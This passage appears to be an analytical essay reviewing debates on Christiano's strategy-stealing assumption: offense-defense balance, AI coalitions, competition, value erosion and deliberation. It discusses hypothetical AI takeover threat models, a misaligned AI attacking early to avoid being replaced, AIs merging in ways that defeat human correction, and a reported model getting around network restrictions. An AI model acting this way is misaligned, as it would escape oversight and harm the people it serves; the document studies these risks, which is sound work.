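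If 99 human groups and one unaligned AI were all equally ready to strike first, there would be a 99% chance that a human group did so, and the symmetry that Taylor's theorem requires would still hold. But hardly any human group wants to kill everyone else, and if one did, the fact that it was human would hardly help the people it killed. The human counterpart to the AI's plan is to destroy the AI, which people can't do until they know it exists.

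Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discussed the general form of this objection in a 2022 essay on what it would take to defend the world against out-of-control AI. An attacker may need few resources, while law, caution and disagreement hold the defenders back. If so, having most of the resources protects the defenders much less than it seems to.

The legal problem is clearest in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an essay by otto.barten and Martin (2025). They considered whether AI systems that follow their users' intentions could protect the world from an AI capable of taking it over. People are responsible for what the defending systems do, so those systems have to obey the law, whereas an attacking AI can copy itself onto any computer it breaks into and hire people with stolen money.

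What the defenders can do depends on who they are. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but can do little outside them. The police can act only in their own country, and only after someone has broken the law, so an AI that broke no laws until it was ready would give them no reason to intervene. An army or a secret service can act abroad, but may start a war by doing so.

Suppose Clara's AI discovers that a hostile AI has hidden copies of itself in hospital computers in forty countries. Clara's AI might be able to delete them all within minutes, but only by breaking into the hospitals' systems. If it won't do that, it has to persuade the hospitals or forty governments to act, and the hostile AI may notice.

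Governments could give defensive AI more freedom, but an AI with permission to search and alter every computer in the world would be dangerous, and so would the people who controlled it. otto.barten and Martin also point out that people may disagree about which AI is the attacker. An AI's owner might not believe it threatens anyone, or might want it to take over because they think it would run the world better.

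### How well defence might work

Defenders have to protect everything an attacker could use, because an attacker has to succeed only once. If there were twenty separate ways to take over the world, and defenders had a 99% chance of blocking each one, there would be an 18% chance that at least one worked. Defenders do better when an attacker has to get past several barriers in a row. Three barriers that each stop 90% of attacks would together stop 99.9%, if they don't share a weakness. otto.barten and Martin recommend layering barriers in this way, but warn that the barriers fail if even one short route to victory, such as gaining control of a weapon of mass destruction, avoids most of them.

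The defenders have advantages too. They can raise money openly, employ many people, speak to the public and work with the authorities. A majority with most of the world's computing power can search its own software for flaws more thoroughly than an attacker can, although every hospital and power station then has to install the fixes. AI could also help detect outbreaks and design vaccines.

Christiano's main reply is that a majority can prevent an attack instead of copying it. This doesn't always require advanced AI. With enough political support, governments can already block an AI project before its developer releases anything. That support is difficult to get, because people have to take the danger seriously before anyone has attacked.

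Humans may get some warning. otto.barten and Martin think a misaligned AI might attack early, with poor odds, if it expected its developers to replace it within months. It might also overestimate its chances. A failed attack could do terrible damage, but it would show people the danger while they could still win. A patient AI that its developers did not plan to replace would give no such warning.

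Critics also disagree about the effect of very fast growth. If AI lets everyone multiply their factories and robots quickly, attackers and defenders might benefit about equally. One critic expected the worst people to benefit more, because they would be the first to devote everything to military production, while other people would hesitate to cover the Moon with weapons factories or overturn the existing balance of power.

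There is little direct evidence about any of this, and otto.barten and Martin acknowledge that current views depend mostly on extrapolation, analogy and thought experiments. The unauthorised attacks in the UK government's simulations, and the OpenAI model that got around its network restrictions, at least show that the basic ingredients exist. OpenAI's monitoring caught that model quickly, but OpenAI owned the computers and knew the model was running on them, advantages that defenders would not have against a hidden attacker.

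otto.barten and Martin conclude that the balance is uncertain and that people might face an existential threat even if they solved alignment. A commenter on their essay thought that defences of this kind could add months or years of safety but would not hold against an AI that could invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. For Christiano's opening case, this means that a 99% share of resources is reassuring only if people use it to build defences before they need them.

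### Whether an attacker would want to destroy everyone

A powerful AI might also decide that destroying people would be unprofitable. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) uses a simple economic model to argue that, under surprisingly weak conditions, an AI seeking wealth would stop short of taking everything. The argument draws partly on the idea of an all-encompassing interest, which economists have used to explain why a ruler who expects to stay in power may tax people instead of robbing them.

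Suppose an AI could either seize $300 billion worth of goods at once and end all human production, or take $40 billion worth a year indefinitely. After eight years, the second plan would have brought in more, so the AI would do better to leave people alive and working.

This logic weakens as machines become able to do everything people do. If robots could produce more than people from the same land and energy, the AI would gain by replacing people. Even an AI that only taxed people might leave them with almost no say in the long-run future. So Thompson's argument is a better reply to the claim that a hostile AI would certainly kill everyone than to the claim that people could lose their influence.

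### Why AI systems might cooperate better than people

People could also fall behind without any threats or attacks if unaligned AI systems were better at working together. In the ninth of Christiano's ways the assumption could fail, unaligned AI systems with 1% of resources form one very efficient coalition, while people with the other 99% can't form 99 coalitions that work as well.

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with incomplete information about each other. Merging avoids some of these difficulties, but it gives the managers and employees of the larger company more opportunities to pursue their own interests. Two AIs might avoid that problem by creating a third AI whose goal combines theirs. For example, an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants staples could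 agree to build an AI that values both equally.

They would not even have to trust each other much. One proposal for a merger goes roughly as follows:

1. The two AIs negotiate the design of a joint AI.
2. They build it somewhere that both can monitor.
3. They transfer their resources to it gradually.
4. Both original AIs shut down, and the joint AI pursues their combined goals.

If they plan the steps well, an AI that cheats at any point only helps the other one.

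In another discussion, Dai used a hypothetical war to show why enforcement matters. Suppose everyone knows that country A would have a 90% chance of conquering country B and the war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die that gives A the same odds. But if nobody can enforce the result, A can invade even if it loses the roll. B's chance of losing its independence then rises from 90% to 99%, so it has no reason to agree. Two AIs that had merged would have no separate armies to break the deal with.

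People who want flexible influence can't easily merge in this way, because they have no finished goals to combine. A merger may also be incompatible with corrigibility. Suppose Clara's AI offers to merge with another AI. If Clara can still shut down the joint AI or change its goals, she can undo the agreement, so the other AI has little reason to accept it. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* concludes that alignment methods meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs.

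The same post rejects a view of the economist Robin Hanson, who compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. He hoped people could live comfortably on their savings if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people's property. The post objects that AI systems that merged would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. AI systems might also be able to leave people out without merging completely. A commenter on the post pointed out that European powers fought one another constantly and still divided much of Africa between them.

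AI systems may not merge this easily. Their goals may be spread through a neural network in a way that even they can't write down. They would still have to agree on how much weight each goal gets, and threats are most useful in that part of bargaining. Software that can copy itself and hide may also break promises more easily than a person with a body and an address. Another critic argued that coordination would probably improve gradually, since current AI systems can't merge at all, giving people time to notice the trend and improve their own methods of cooperating.

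### Pooling influence without agreeing on values

Christiano expected this failure to be manageable because people who want flexible influence can pool it in other ways. He suggested holding lotteries, dividing the proceeds of joint ventures, and voting to overrule particular uses of shared resources.

For example, ten groups with $10 billion each might earn 7% a year separately, or 10% if they combined their money under one plan. After thirty years, each group would have about $76 billion on its own. The combined fund would have about $1.7 trillion, or $174 billion for each group.

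In a lottery, one of the ten groups would win control of the whole fund at the start. The groups wouldn't need to agree on how to use the money, and each could still expect $174 billion on average, but nine of them would end up with nothing. A group might accept this if the likely winners had values similar to its own, but not if one of them wanted to fill the universe with paperclips. The losers would also have the same temptation as country A, so somebody would have to enforce the result. The groups could reduce these problems by investing together now and holding the lottery later, after thinking longer about their values, and they wouldn't need it if they had come to agree by then.

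Dividing the proceeds is safer, because every group keeps its own share and can decide later what to do with it. This works well for money, energy and computing power, but badly for things that lose their value when divided, such as the command of an army or the right to write a planet's laws. The groups also have to manage the fund together for thirty years before they divide it, and their disagreements could use up much of the extra return.

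Votes could protect people from the worst decisions under either arrangement. The groups might let the lottery's winner spend the fund freely unless seven of the other nine voted to forbid a particular use, such as building a weapon that endangers everyone. If any one group could block a decision, it could demand a large payment for its consent, as the Y-agents did. If blocking a decision required all nine, a reckless winner would need only one ally to go ahead.

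These methods are good enough to make Christiano's optimism reasonable when the competition is slow and people mostly trust one another. They don't have to match a perfect merger, because a large majority can tolerate growing slightly, but not much, more slowly than its rivals.

Clara could also make it easier for others to do business with her AI without giving up control of it. She might promise to leave her money in a joint fund for thirty years, and have an independent party hold it so that she couldn't withdraw it early, while keeping the right to shut down or correct the AI. People already make commitments like this in contracts. Her partners would still have to accept that she might replace the AI.

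## Present spending, moral limits and long-run competition

An unaligned AI could also gain influence faster than people without threatening anyone, because it cares only about its long-run goal. People want hospitals, holidays and time with their children as well as influence over the distant future, and most would refuse to get richer by cheating or killing. This is the last of the eleven ways Christiano lists that the strategy-stealing assumption could fail.

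Suppose an AI with 1% of the world's resources invests everything it has, while people with the other 99% invest a tenth of theirs. People invest 9.9% of the world's resources and the AI invests 1%, so the AI accounts for about 9% of all investment. If long-run influence follows investment, the AI ends up with about nine times the share it started with. If people invested half of their resources, the AI's share of investment would be about 2%.

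Christiano thought this might give the AI a one-time advantage but would not change the basic dynamics of strategy stealing. As a first approximation, he suggested counting only the resources that serve people's long-term preferences. The AI then starts with 9% instead of 1%, and people can still keep the other 91%. He expected most of what people want in the near term to be compatible with defending themselves and gaining resources, but he was not confident.

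Wei Dai found the answer too glib, because people might conclude on reflection that they should have cared much more about the long run. They would then have lost part of the future by mistake, and even a one-time loss could be very large. Christiano replied that he did worry about people not understanding or caring about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new opportunities to damage it.

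### One-time and lasting advantages

Whether the AI's advantage is one-time depends on how people spend. Suppose they put a tenth of their resources into a fund, spend the rest, and never draw on the fund. If the fund earns the same rate of return as the AI, the AI's share of the total stays at 9%.

Now suppose that people keep all their resources but spend nine-tenths of their income every year, and that everyone earns a 10% annual return. The AI's resources grow by 10% a year and people's grow by 1%, so the AI overtakes them after about 54 years. People save a tenth in both cases, but here they save a tenth of each year's income, which permanently slows their growth.

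The difference compounds, just as it does when aligned AI grows more slowly than its rivals. With continuous compounding, an AI that starts with 1% against 99% and grows one percentage point a year faster reaches parity in about 460 years. With a lead of ten points, it takes about 46 years. (The time is the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, divided by the lead.)

Several things could make the difference last. Dai pointed out that people's preferences may be inconsistent over time. Someone may sincerely plan to start saving next year, then postpone it again when next year comes. A fund that nobody is allowed to spend would solve this, but each new generation has its own needs and never agreed to leave the fund alone.

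People may also have to pay for things that benefit their rivals. As Lukas Finnveden noted in *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a small group has less reason to contribute to public goods but benefits from them as much as a large one. If people spend money every year clearing debris from orbit, for example, the AI's satellites become safer too, and the AI can invest the money it would have spent helping.

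The difference could also shrink as people get richer. Spending that takes 90% of people's income today would take only 0.9% of an income a hundred times larger, so people who were content with a comfortable life could eventually save nearly everything. But their wants might grow with their income. Shares would also stop shifting if nobody could grow any further, for instance because no unclaimed resources were left. If that happened within a century, a lead of one percentage point a year would do little harm, because people would still have more than 97%.

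### Why competition might favour patience

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano responded to the common fear that competition will eventually eliminate altruism and leave only selfish agents. He argued that natural selection does not favour selfishness as such, because anyone who cares about the future has a reason to survive and gain resources.

Suppose Ann wants to fill the universe with happy people and Bob wants to fill it with copies of himself. If Ann spent everything on making people happy today, Bob could take over the galaxy. So she will gather resources as he does, or work with others to stop him, and pursue her own aims later. This is the central idea of strategy stealing.

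History does not look like this, and Christiano offered two explanations. One is that animals rarely plan backwards from a distant goal. They have immediate drives, and the animals that multiply are those whose drives lead them to do so. Similarly, organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while others find it hard to expand without compromising their values.

The other explanation is value drift between generations, which affects organisations too. A charitable foundation can grow only by hiring people, whose values gradually change what it does. Christiano thought machines that plan far ahead and copy their values faithfully could remove both obstacles. Selection would then favour patience. For example, patient investors would end up with most of the wealth, and people who care what government will look like in a hundred years would use their political influence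 to shape it rather than to win victories today.

If he is right, an unaligned AI would not necessarily overtake humanity even if most people save very little. In the following example, the AI and a patient minority of people reinvest everything, and their resources grow by 10% a year, while everyone else's grow by 1%.

| Group | Share at the start | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
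| Unaligned AI | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Patient people | 9% | 80% | 90% |
| Everyone else | 90% | 11% | 0.2% |

The AI's share levels off at 10% because the patient people's holdings grow as fast as the AI's. So Christiano's claim of a one-time advantage is correct here, even though most people never start saving. But the result depends on how much the patient people own at the start. If they had 1% instead of 9%, the AI's share would level off at 50%.

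Everyone else loses nearly all of their influence, so the outcome depends heavily on what the patient people want. Christiano was fairly optimistic, because he expected people's long-term preferences to be mostly altruistic and open to reflection. He thought that if humanity bargained successfully, the resulting mixture of values might be ten times worse than his own, judged by his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse.

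A commenter doubted that humans could build machines with stable values in time, or that such machines would be efficient enough to survive competition with other designs. Christiano thought people would more likely than not get through the transition with their values intact, but his confidence was well below 90%. He added that a rival unable to reason about the future could win in the long run only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else.

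### Crawford's objections

Neil Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, divided Christiano's argument into three premises and objected to each:

1. The people who care most about the future will have disproportionate influence over it.
2. Their values are only modestly worse than Christiano's own.
3. If both of these are true, the future will be good by Christiano's standards.

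Crawford's main objection to the second premise is that fanatics care about the future too. A religious or political movement may plan for a thousand years and want something that Christiano would find appalling.

Crawford used the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory, to show what could happen. If group *i* has a share *x*<sub>*i*</sub> of the population and spreads at the rate *f*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the average rate is *f̄*, then:

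d*x*<sub>*i*</sub>/d*t* = *x*<sub>*i*</sub> (*f*<sub>*i*</sub> − *f̄*)

A group that spreads faster than average gains share, and one that spreads more slowly loses it. Suppose that 1% of people care about the future and roughly share Christiano's values, and that they spread at a rate of 1.1 a year while everyone else spreads at a rate of 1. They reach 5% after about 17 years and eventually approach 100%. (Crawford gives seven years for the first figure, which doesn't fit the equation.)

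If Christiano's allies instead spread at a much faster rate of 1.5, but a fanatical group starts with 0.2% of the population and spreads at 1.8, the allies peak at about 20% after eight years. By then, the fanatics already make up about half.

Crawford admitted that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead forever, and gave an example with ten fanatical groups, which each start with 9.5%, and Christiano's allies, who start with 5%. The fanatical groups take turns spreading fastest, so that at any time one spreads at a rate of 2 and the other nine at 0.8. Christiano's allies always spread at 1.5, so they can eventually outnumber the fanatics even though one fanatical group is always spreading faster than they are.

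Real groups don't have fixed rates, so the model can't predict who will win. Careful, impartial people might attract more followers and use technology better, but Crawford answered that fanatical movements have often spread quickly in times of fear, can learn to use new technology, and are less likely to hesitate before using it ruthlessly. An unaligned AI may have the same advantages. It can also be as patient as people, so Christiano's argument about patience gives people no edge over it.

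Crawford disputed the first premise, arguing that people who care about the distant future have more reason to avoid drastic action because they are more aware that it could go wrong and that their own values might be mistaken. Someone with short-term aims may not hesitate and may still change the future a great deal, for example by reshaping a country's institutions for personal gain.

This is a good objection to the claim that patient people will shape the future, but a weaker one to strategy stealing, because a politician who changes the next century by accident does not gain resources to direct it. Caution is a more serious handicap against a reckless AI with a long-term goal.

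The third premise could be false because even patient people with good values might build an AI that doesn't share those values, or might permanently commit to values they would later reject. Crawford concluded that people should be deeply uncertain about whether the future will be good.

### Rivals that value only expansion

In a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values are a competitive disadvantage in themselves. By good values he meant things like caring about beauty, consciousness, pleasure and the weak. He set aside the problem of aligning AI and accepted that human workers could not compete with machines.

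People's values could still compete if AI did the work. Carlsmith compared this to parents who hire a security guard. The guard does the work, the parents decide its purpose, and the children benefit. Similarly, an AI could earn money and fight wars for people who were very bad at both.

Carlsmith's main counterexample to the strategy-stealing assumption is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to consume resources and spread as fast as possible. If burning an entire galaxy let an agent reach the next one 1% sooner, someone who wanted to fill the galaxy with concert halls would still refuse, as would an AI that wanted paperclips, because nothing would be left to build with. A locust would burn the galaxy and get ahead of both. Nobody knows whether burning so much would speed up space travel.

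An agreement between the competitors would not solve this problem. In an ordinary arms race, both sides would rather spend the money on something else, so they have a reason to negotiate if they can trust each other. A locust likes building weapons and burning galaxies, so it has no reason to agree to stop.

Carlsmith also described less exotic ways for good values to lose. People with good values may refuse to lie or steal when a rival will do both. The most effective plan may involve suffering or tyranny, so it would be bad even if it succeeded. An agent that doesn't care whether its successors share its values can skip the work of making sure they do. Agents that never reflect may win by methods they would regret if they thought about them.

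In 2019, Dai suggested an extreme case of the second problem. An unaligned AI might gain resources fastest by running huge numbers of programs that suffer, or might do this deliberately so that people could not copy its strategy. Christiano was not sure that the deliberate version was possible.

An audience member objected that bad values can be a handicap too, since some unpleasant agents also have rules they won't break. Carlsmith agreed that his argument was slightly unfair, because he could choose the opponent from all possible value systems. People may never face an opponent that wants exactly what would defeat them. This is a reasonable defence against the locust example, but it helps less with lying and stealing, because a rival with almost any goal could gain from those.

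Another questioner thought that people were more likely to face partial locusts than pure ones. Carlsmith replied that competitive pressure would work gradually. For example, an AI company that starts to value growth for its own sake may grow slightly faster than one that wants growth only to do something useful later. Competition then rewards each further step in that direction.

Carlsmith left open whether a universe of locusts would have any value. The locusts would need to be very intelligent to build spaceships and solve new problems, and that kind of intelligence might always come with some consciousness. They might also form something as varied as an ecosystem. But he found it plausible that unrestricted competition would be really bad, and he thought this was reason enough for people not to simply accept it.

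### Strong defences and agreements in space

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk replied that locusts could probably not take much from anyone who had settled a star system first. Distances in space are so great, and attacks require so many resources, that the settlers might be able to protect the system with a small fraction of its resources. The commenter thought this about 80% likely and concluded that unrestricted competition with locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20% on average.

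The 80% is a personal judgement, and the commenter listed several things that could undermine it. The most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge an attack, and an attacker might be able to make stars explode or collapse. The commenter also gave around a 40% chance that some agents could cause vacuum decay, but did not count this as a failure of defence because the attacker would gain no resources from it, even though the defenders would lose their galaxy.

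Strong defence also makes it more important to arrive first, which puts groups that delay in order to reflect at a disadvantage. As Christiano argued, delaying colonisation by a few decades would barely reduce the total resources that civilisation can reach, but it could greatly change how rivals divide them. If two groups send probes in every direction from the same planet at the same speed, the group that leaves a year earlier reaches every star first. If first arrivals can defend what they find, the group that leaves later could end up with almost nothing.

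An agreement to wait, or to divide up space before anyone launches, would remove this penalty. People and an AI that wants paperclips might both sign it if neither was sure of winning the race. Locusts would sign only if they feared losing, so the agreement would need enforcement.

Governments in space might be necessary even if defence were easy. Another commenter pointed out that someone could fill a well-defended star system with suffering, and nobody else could intervene. If attack were easy, distant settlements might later fight one another. The commenter thought good government in space was achievable, even though people have failed to govern well for thousands of years, because that is a short time and their descendants will have better technology.

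Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least from locust-like agents. If humanity restrained itself and then met aliens who had not, it might lose to them. He thought this fairly unlikely, because he guessed that life is too rare for humanity ever to meet aliens.

### Taxing savers and forbidding ruthless methods

Christiano suggested that a majority could take back the AI's advantage by taxing savers. In the opening example, the AI owns 1 part in 10.9 of all investment, so to bring its share back to 1%, people would have to take about 89% of its resources and add them to their own investments. If people saved a tenth of their income each year while the AI saved all of its own, a 90% tax on the AI's income would keep the two growing at the same rate. Both measures are more like confiscation than ordinary taxes. But if everyone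 earns a 10% return, a 10% tax on the AI's income would be enough to cancel a growth lead of one percentage point a year, so taxes are better suited to small, lasting advantages.

The tax's effect depends on who pays it and how governments use the revenue. A tax on every saver would also fall on the patient people who keep pace with the AI. If governments spent the revenue on present needs, the tax would slow these people and the AI equally, without narrowing the gap between them. If governments put the revenue into a long-term public fund, people's share of wealth would rise. The AI would try to hide its wealth or move it somewhere with lower taxes.

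A majority could forbid ruthless methods. Suppose an AI's mining company earns an extra 3% a year by poisoning rivers. People can ban the practice and fine the company more than it gains, so that other companies can compete without poisoning rivers too. Societies already do this with fraud and child labour, which suggests that moral limits need not be a competitive disadvantage if everyone has to respect them.

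The ban has to apply nearly everywhere, and the authorities have to notice violations. A single country that allowed programs to suffer could attract data centres from all the others. Some violations, such as secret attacks, also benefit the violators before anyone can punish them. When the rival values growth for its own sake, banning particular methods may not be enough, and people might have to stop anyone from creating such agents.

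That would require far more control than ordinary law. Carlsmith compared it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Rulers with the power to stop any dangerous competitor could also use it against harmless ones, or to protect their own position by shutting out better rivals. They might also prevent people from growing and learning, which is much of what the control was supposed to protect.

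### When nobody chooses the outcome

Competition could change the future even if no group with bad values ever won. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition moves the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. If this permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, it is what the researcher Allan Dafoe called value erosion.

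Farming may be a historical example. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they could support more people on the same land, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, most hunter-gatherers moved away, died or became farmers themselves. Nobody decided that the world should live by farming, and probably few people would have chosen it.

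Competition could similarly change minds that run on computers. Owners might repeatedly copy the hardest-working ones and modify them to work even harder. In an extreme case, which Assadi takes from Bostrom, such minds might lose consciousness if being conscious did not help them work. People who let their AI systems compete for centuries could then end up with plenty of influence but no one who still wanted to use it as they had intended.

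AI could also prevent this. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age or die, can correct errors in their stored goals, and might be restored to an earlier version if their goals began to change. But a civilisation that checks and restores its AI systems uses resources that a less careful rival saves.

Assadi argues that humanity can avoid an evolutionary future only if at least one of three conditions holds:

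- A world government can forbid practices that are profitable but that nobody wants to see spread.
- Separate groups coordinate well enough to do the same without a government.
- Defence is so strong that a group can ignore its competitors without losing what it has.

This gives a lower limit for the risk. Suppose there is a 70% chance that no world government forms, a 60% chance that coordination then fails too, and a 50% chance that defence is also too weak. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 70% × 60% × 50% = 21%, setting aside extinction and an AI takeover. These numbers are invented, but they show that anyone who dismisses the risk has to be very confident about at least one of the conditions.

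Groups have sometimes managed shared resources without relying on a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences and drawing lots for fishing spots. They moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places, and they enforced the rules themselves.

It would be much harder to check whether rival powers were secretly building faster AI systems or space probes. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest based on an imaginary disarmament treaty. Entrants wrote software to confirm that objects were nuclear warheads, and it had to look honest to expert readers while helping one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with hardly any nuclear material in it, so a country could claim credit for destroying warheads it had kept.

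A world government could inspect more thoroughly, but it could also become a tyranny with no rivals left to expose its failures or overthrow it. Even if a world government lasted a million years, it might then break up, and competition would resume.

If people could defend themselves well enough, they could stop competing without everyone else agreeing to stop. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them by sea. In the distant future, people might compete hard until they had secured some territory, then stop and live as they wished. Galaxies will eventually be too far apart for anything to travel between them, but that is tens of billions of years away. Until such a defence exists, people may have to give up present comforts for the sake of a distant future, and it is uncertain whether they would be willing to.

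## Keeping deliberation apart from competition

Even if people keep their share of influence, they might use it badly, because decades of competing could leave them with values they would once have rejected, or because they never get round to thinking about what they want. In 2021 Christiano described intent alignment as one step towards a broader goal he called decoupling deliberation from competition.

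He used "deliberation" to mean thinking about what one wants, learning about the world, talking to other people, resolving disagreements, and finding better ways to do all of this. Competition includes making money, racing to build infrastructure, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. Both change the people who take part. Competitors have to become the kind of people who win, which may mean relying on whichever AI is available first and adopting whatever ideology spreads best. People who deliberate can try to become who they want to be, and can wait to leave a decision to an AI until they trust its judgement more than their own.

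### Pausing competition or decoupling it

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about what the future should look like and compete for influence over it. They could agree to stop competing until they have worked out their differences. They would have to halt any fighting, as well as any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano thought this too uncertain and too far off to rely on, though he did not dismiss it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress, which would slow one part of the competition.

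Decoupling means that Alice and Bob keep competing but prevent the competition from affecting what they conclude. Without AI, they can do this only to a limited extent. They could compete now and deliberate later, but thirty years of political campaigns would change who they are.

With aligned AI, Alice and her competitors can each hand the competition to an AI system that earns money, fights if necessary and keeps its user safe. Before long, Alice's own efforts would add so little that she could stay out of the competition without losing anything. She could spend twenty years arguing with her friends about how much animals matter, then tell her AI what to do with the influence it had gathered. If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, she would not have fallen behind. With unaligned AI, the best way for her to compete might be to build systems that seek power for themselves, and the future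 would then reflect whatever goals the most capable AI systems tend to have.

One commenter doubted that Alice could stay out of the competition. Competition tends to become stranger as rivals look for moves that nobody expects, and in a strange enough situation there may be no fact about what Alice intends. Suppose a rival offers her AI an alliance if it creates a million digital workers within the hour. If Alice has never considered whether digital workers can suffer, her AI must guess, refuse or ask her to deliberate within the hour. The commenter expected people to be overwhelmed quickly unless something limited the competition. Alice's AI could choose whatever is easiest to undo, but a rival without that constraint will sometimes get ahead.

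Decoupling deliberation from competition would also create political losers, as Christiano acknowledged. Anyone rich enough to buy a lot of advertising would lose from limits on persuasion. People who only want something from Earth to spread through the universe may prefer that competition keep shaping everyone's values. Both groups have a reason to use their advantages while they can.

### Learning from people who may be manipulating you

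Alice needs other people in order to deliberate well. They know things she doesn't, point out her mistakes, and can present a view as someone who believes it would. But the same conversations let Bob choose which facts she hears and play on her fears, and the persuasion experiments suggest that she might not notice.

The possibility of manipulation also gives Alice and Bob a reason to hurry. If Bob becomes much smarter first, he can manipulate Alice, so she may let an AI she doesn't fully trust do her thinking rather than fall behind. Christiano did not think intent alignment would solve these problems. He credited Wei Dai with much of his account of them.

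He suggested that Alice and Bob could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time. They could still deal with each other but would not really learn from each other. Or they could agree not to race ahead and not to use certain kinds of manipulation, and whole societies could adopt similar rules. It would be best to agree early, before anyone suspects that someone else is twisting the rules to gain power.

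Separation makes it harder to come back together, because Bob might decide while they are apart to treat Alice as an enemy, and hide this when they meet. Christiano suggested that they could show each other detailed records of what had happened to them, or each join a new community set up for the purpose, whose origins the other could trust. He called these approaches exotic and expected that people would never fully separate deliberation from competition here.

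Another commenter thought that small groups whose members trusted one another could still deliberate, but that mistrust would stop them from sharing their insights with everyone else. If one group discovered a terrible moral mistake that everybody was making, outsiders might not be able to tell the discovery from an attempt to manipulate them. Dai said that in a sane civilisation many people would already be studying what counts as manipulation and how to enforce agreements against it, but that as far as he could tell almost nobody was.

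### Competition as a check on bad thinking

If people keep their resources no matter how badly they reason, some will waste them. Christiano imagined a person who never wants to consider what her resources are for, a community whose bad habits of reasoning lead it to insane conclusions, and a person so careless that, given enough time, he is bound to build a misaligned AI or drive himself mad. They would normally lose influence to more careful people, but perfectly decoupling deliberation from competition would protect them. Christiano was often grateful that some bad habits of thought would probably die out, and he found it a bit scary to imagine a world where the only remedy was to wait for people to give them up.

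Careful people could apply the check to themselves by looking for choices that would make them lose in open competition and asking whether they still endorsed them. For example, a community that stops teaching statistics because its members find the subject depressing might notice that its investments would soon do worse than its neighbours'. It would then have to decide whether the losses were worth accepting or a sign that it had gone wrong.

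Christiano feared that most people are not this careful. He therefore hoped to keep some safe kinds of competition, such as countries trying to be better places to live. He also considered restricting what people may do until they show reasonably high competence. But somebody would have to decide who was competent, and rivals would compete to control that decision.

Dai went further and wondered whether hardly anyone can deliberate well without competition. He thought today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match European living standards. Without such pressure, he thought, societies could easily regress, and nobody knew how to prevent it.

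Dai and Christiano each estimated how much of the future's potential value people would lose by deliberating badly. Dai thought it could easily be more than 50%. Christiano guessed 10% from easy failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from hard ones. He thought competition might halve the first loss but would do little about most of the second. On his figures, keeping competition as a check would save about 5% of the future's value, which is worth having but probably less than people would lose if competition shaped everyone's values.

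Dai accepted that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, since nobody can see the far future, but he thought the current decline was severe. In local policy debates, he saw people judge arguments by the speaker's race and sex. Several people close to him, including one he had trusted with a great deal of his money, had become certain that a US presidential election was stolen, and he couldn't persuade them otherwise.

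Dai also suggested how standards might drift. Beliefs are partly signals, like clothes, so they may change as randomly as fashions do. If so, some groups may have found good standards by luck and spread them through competition, and without competition nothing would correct the next random change. New technology can also damage people's reasoning unintentionally, as he thought cable news and social media had done. And people argue partly to show off their intelligence or loyalty, which helps them find allies, partners and jobs. Dai asked what would happen to this motive once AI did the competing.

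Christiano saw little evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread. He thought many of the scenarios where societies slide a long way back depend on insecure property and threats of violence, whereas he was imagining a world where everyone is safe and comfortable. Dai might reply that comfort makes the problem worse, because a government that can always feed its people never has to admit that its ideology has failed. Christiano considered this possibility, using communist China as the example, but didn't see much evidence for it.

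Neither Dai nor Christiano had strong evidence. Dai's examples cover a few years in one country, and no society has spent centuries both secure and free of competition, so there is no direct historical test of Christiano's view. Optimists have to answer Dai's question of what would get nearly everyone thinking sensibly again. Honest AI advisers might do this, but only for people who want to know whether they are wrong. Christiano agreed that the problem was about as important as AI alignment, and guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment.

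### Bargains before and after the winner is known

Even honest, careful people may be too slow to reach an agreement. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an even chance of ending up with 90% of all resources, while the other gets 10%. Both have good reason to agree now to an equal split, because each still expects half and neither risks being left with a tenth. But if they are still discussing the terms when Alice's AI wins, she would give up 40% of all resources by signing and gain nothing.

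Christiano worried that if they made a precise agreement quickly, they might not get the kind of deliberation they wanted, so he suggested a minimal agreement instead. For example, they could both avoid learning the result of the competition until they had agreed on something better. Or they could promise that, long after the competition, the winner would share resources according to an accurate prediction of what they would have agreed to if neither had ever learned who won.

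If Alice and Bob had agreed on nothing, Alice could still act fairly after winning. Once technology was advanced enough, she could simulate what Bob would have done if he had won, and treat him as generously as the simulated Bob treated her. Bob would have done the same in her place, so Alice can't be sure that her victory is real. She may be a simulation that Bob is running to decide how generous to be to the real Alice, who lost. She can then negotiate with the simulated Bob, who believes he is the real one talking to a simulated Alice, and neither knows who holds the power.

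The idea works only if the winner is willing to run the simulation and the loser would have run it too. If Alice is sure that Bob would have kept everything, she has no reason to think she is in his simulation. The idea may therefore help two fairly decent people who ran out of time, but not someone who loses to a ruthless rival. Christiano called such ideas pretty weird and had no real solution, though this problem worried him less than persuasion did.

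### The long reflection

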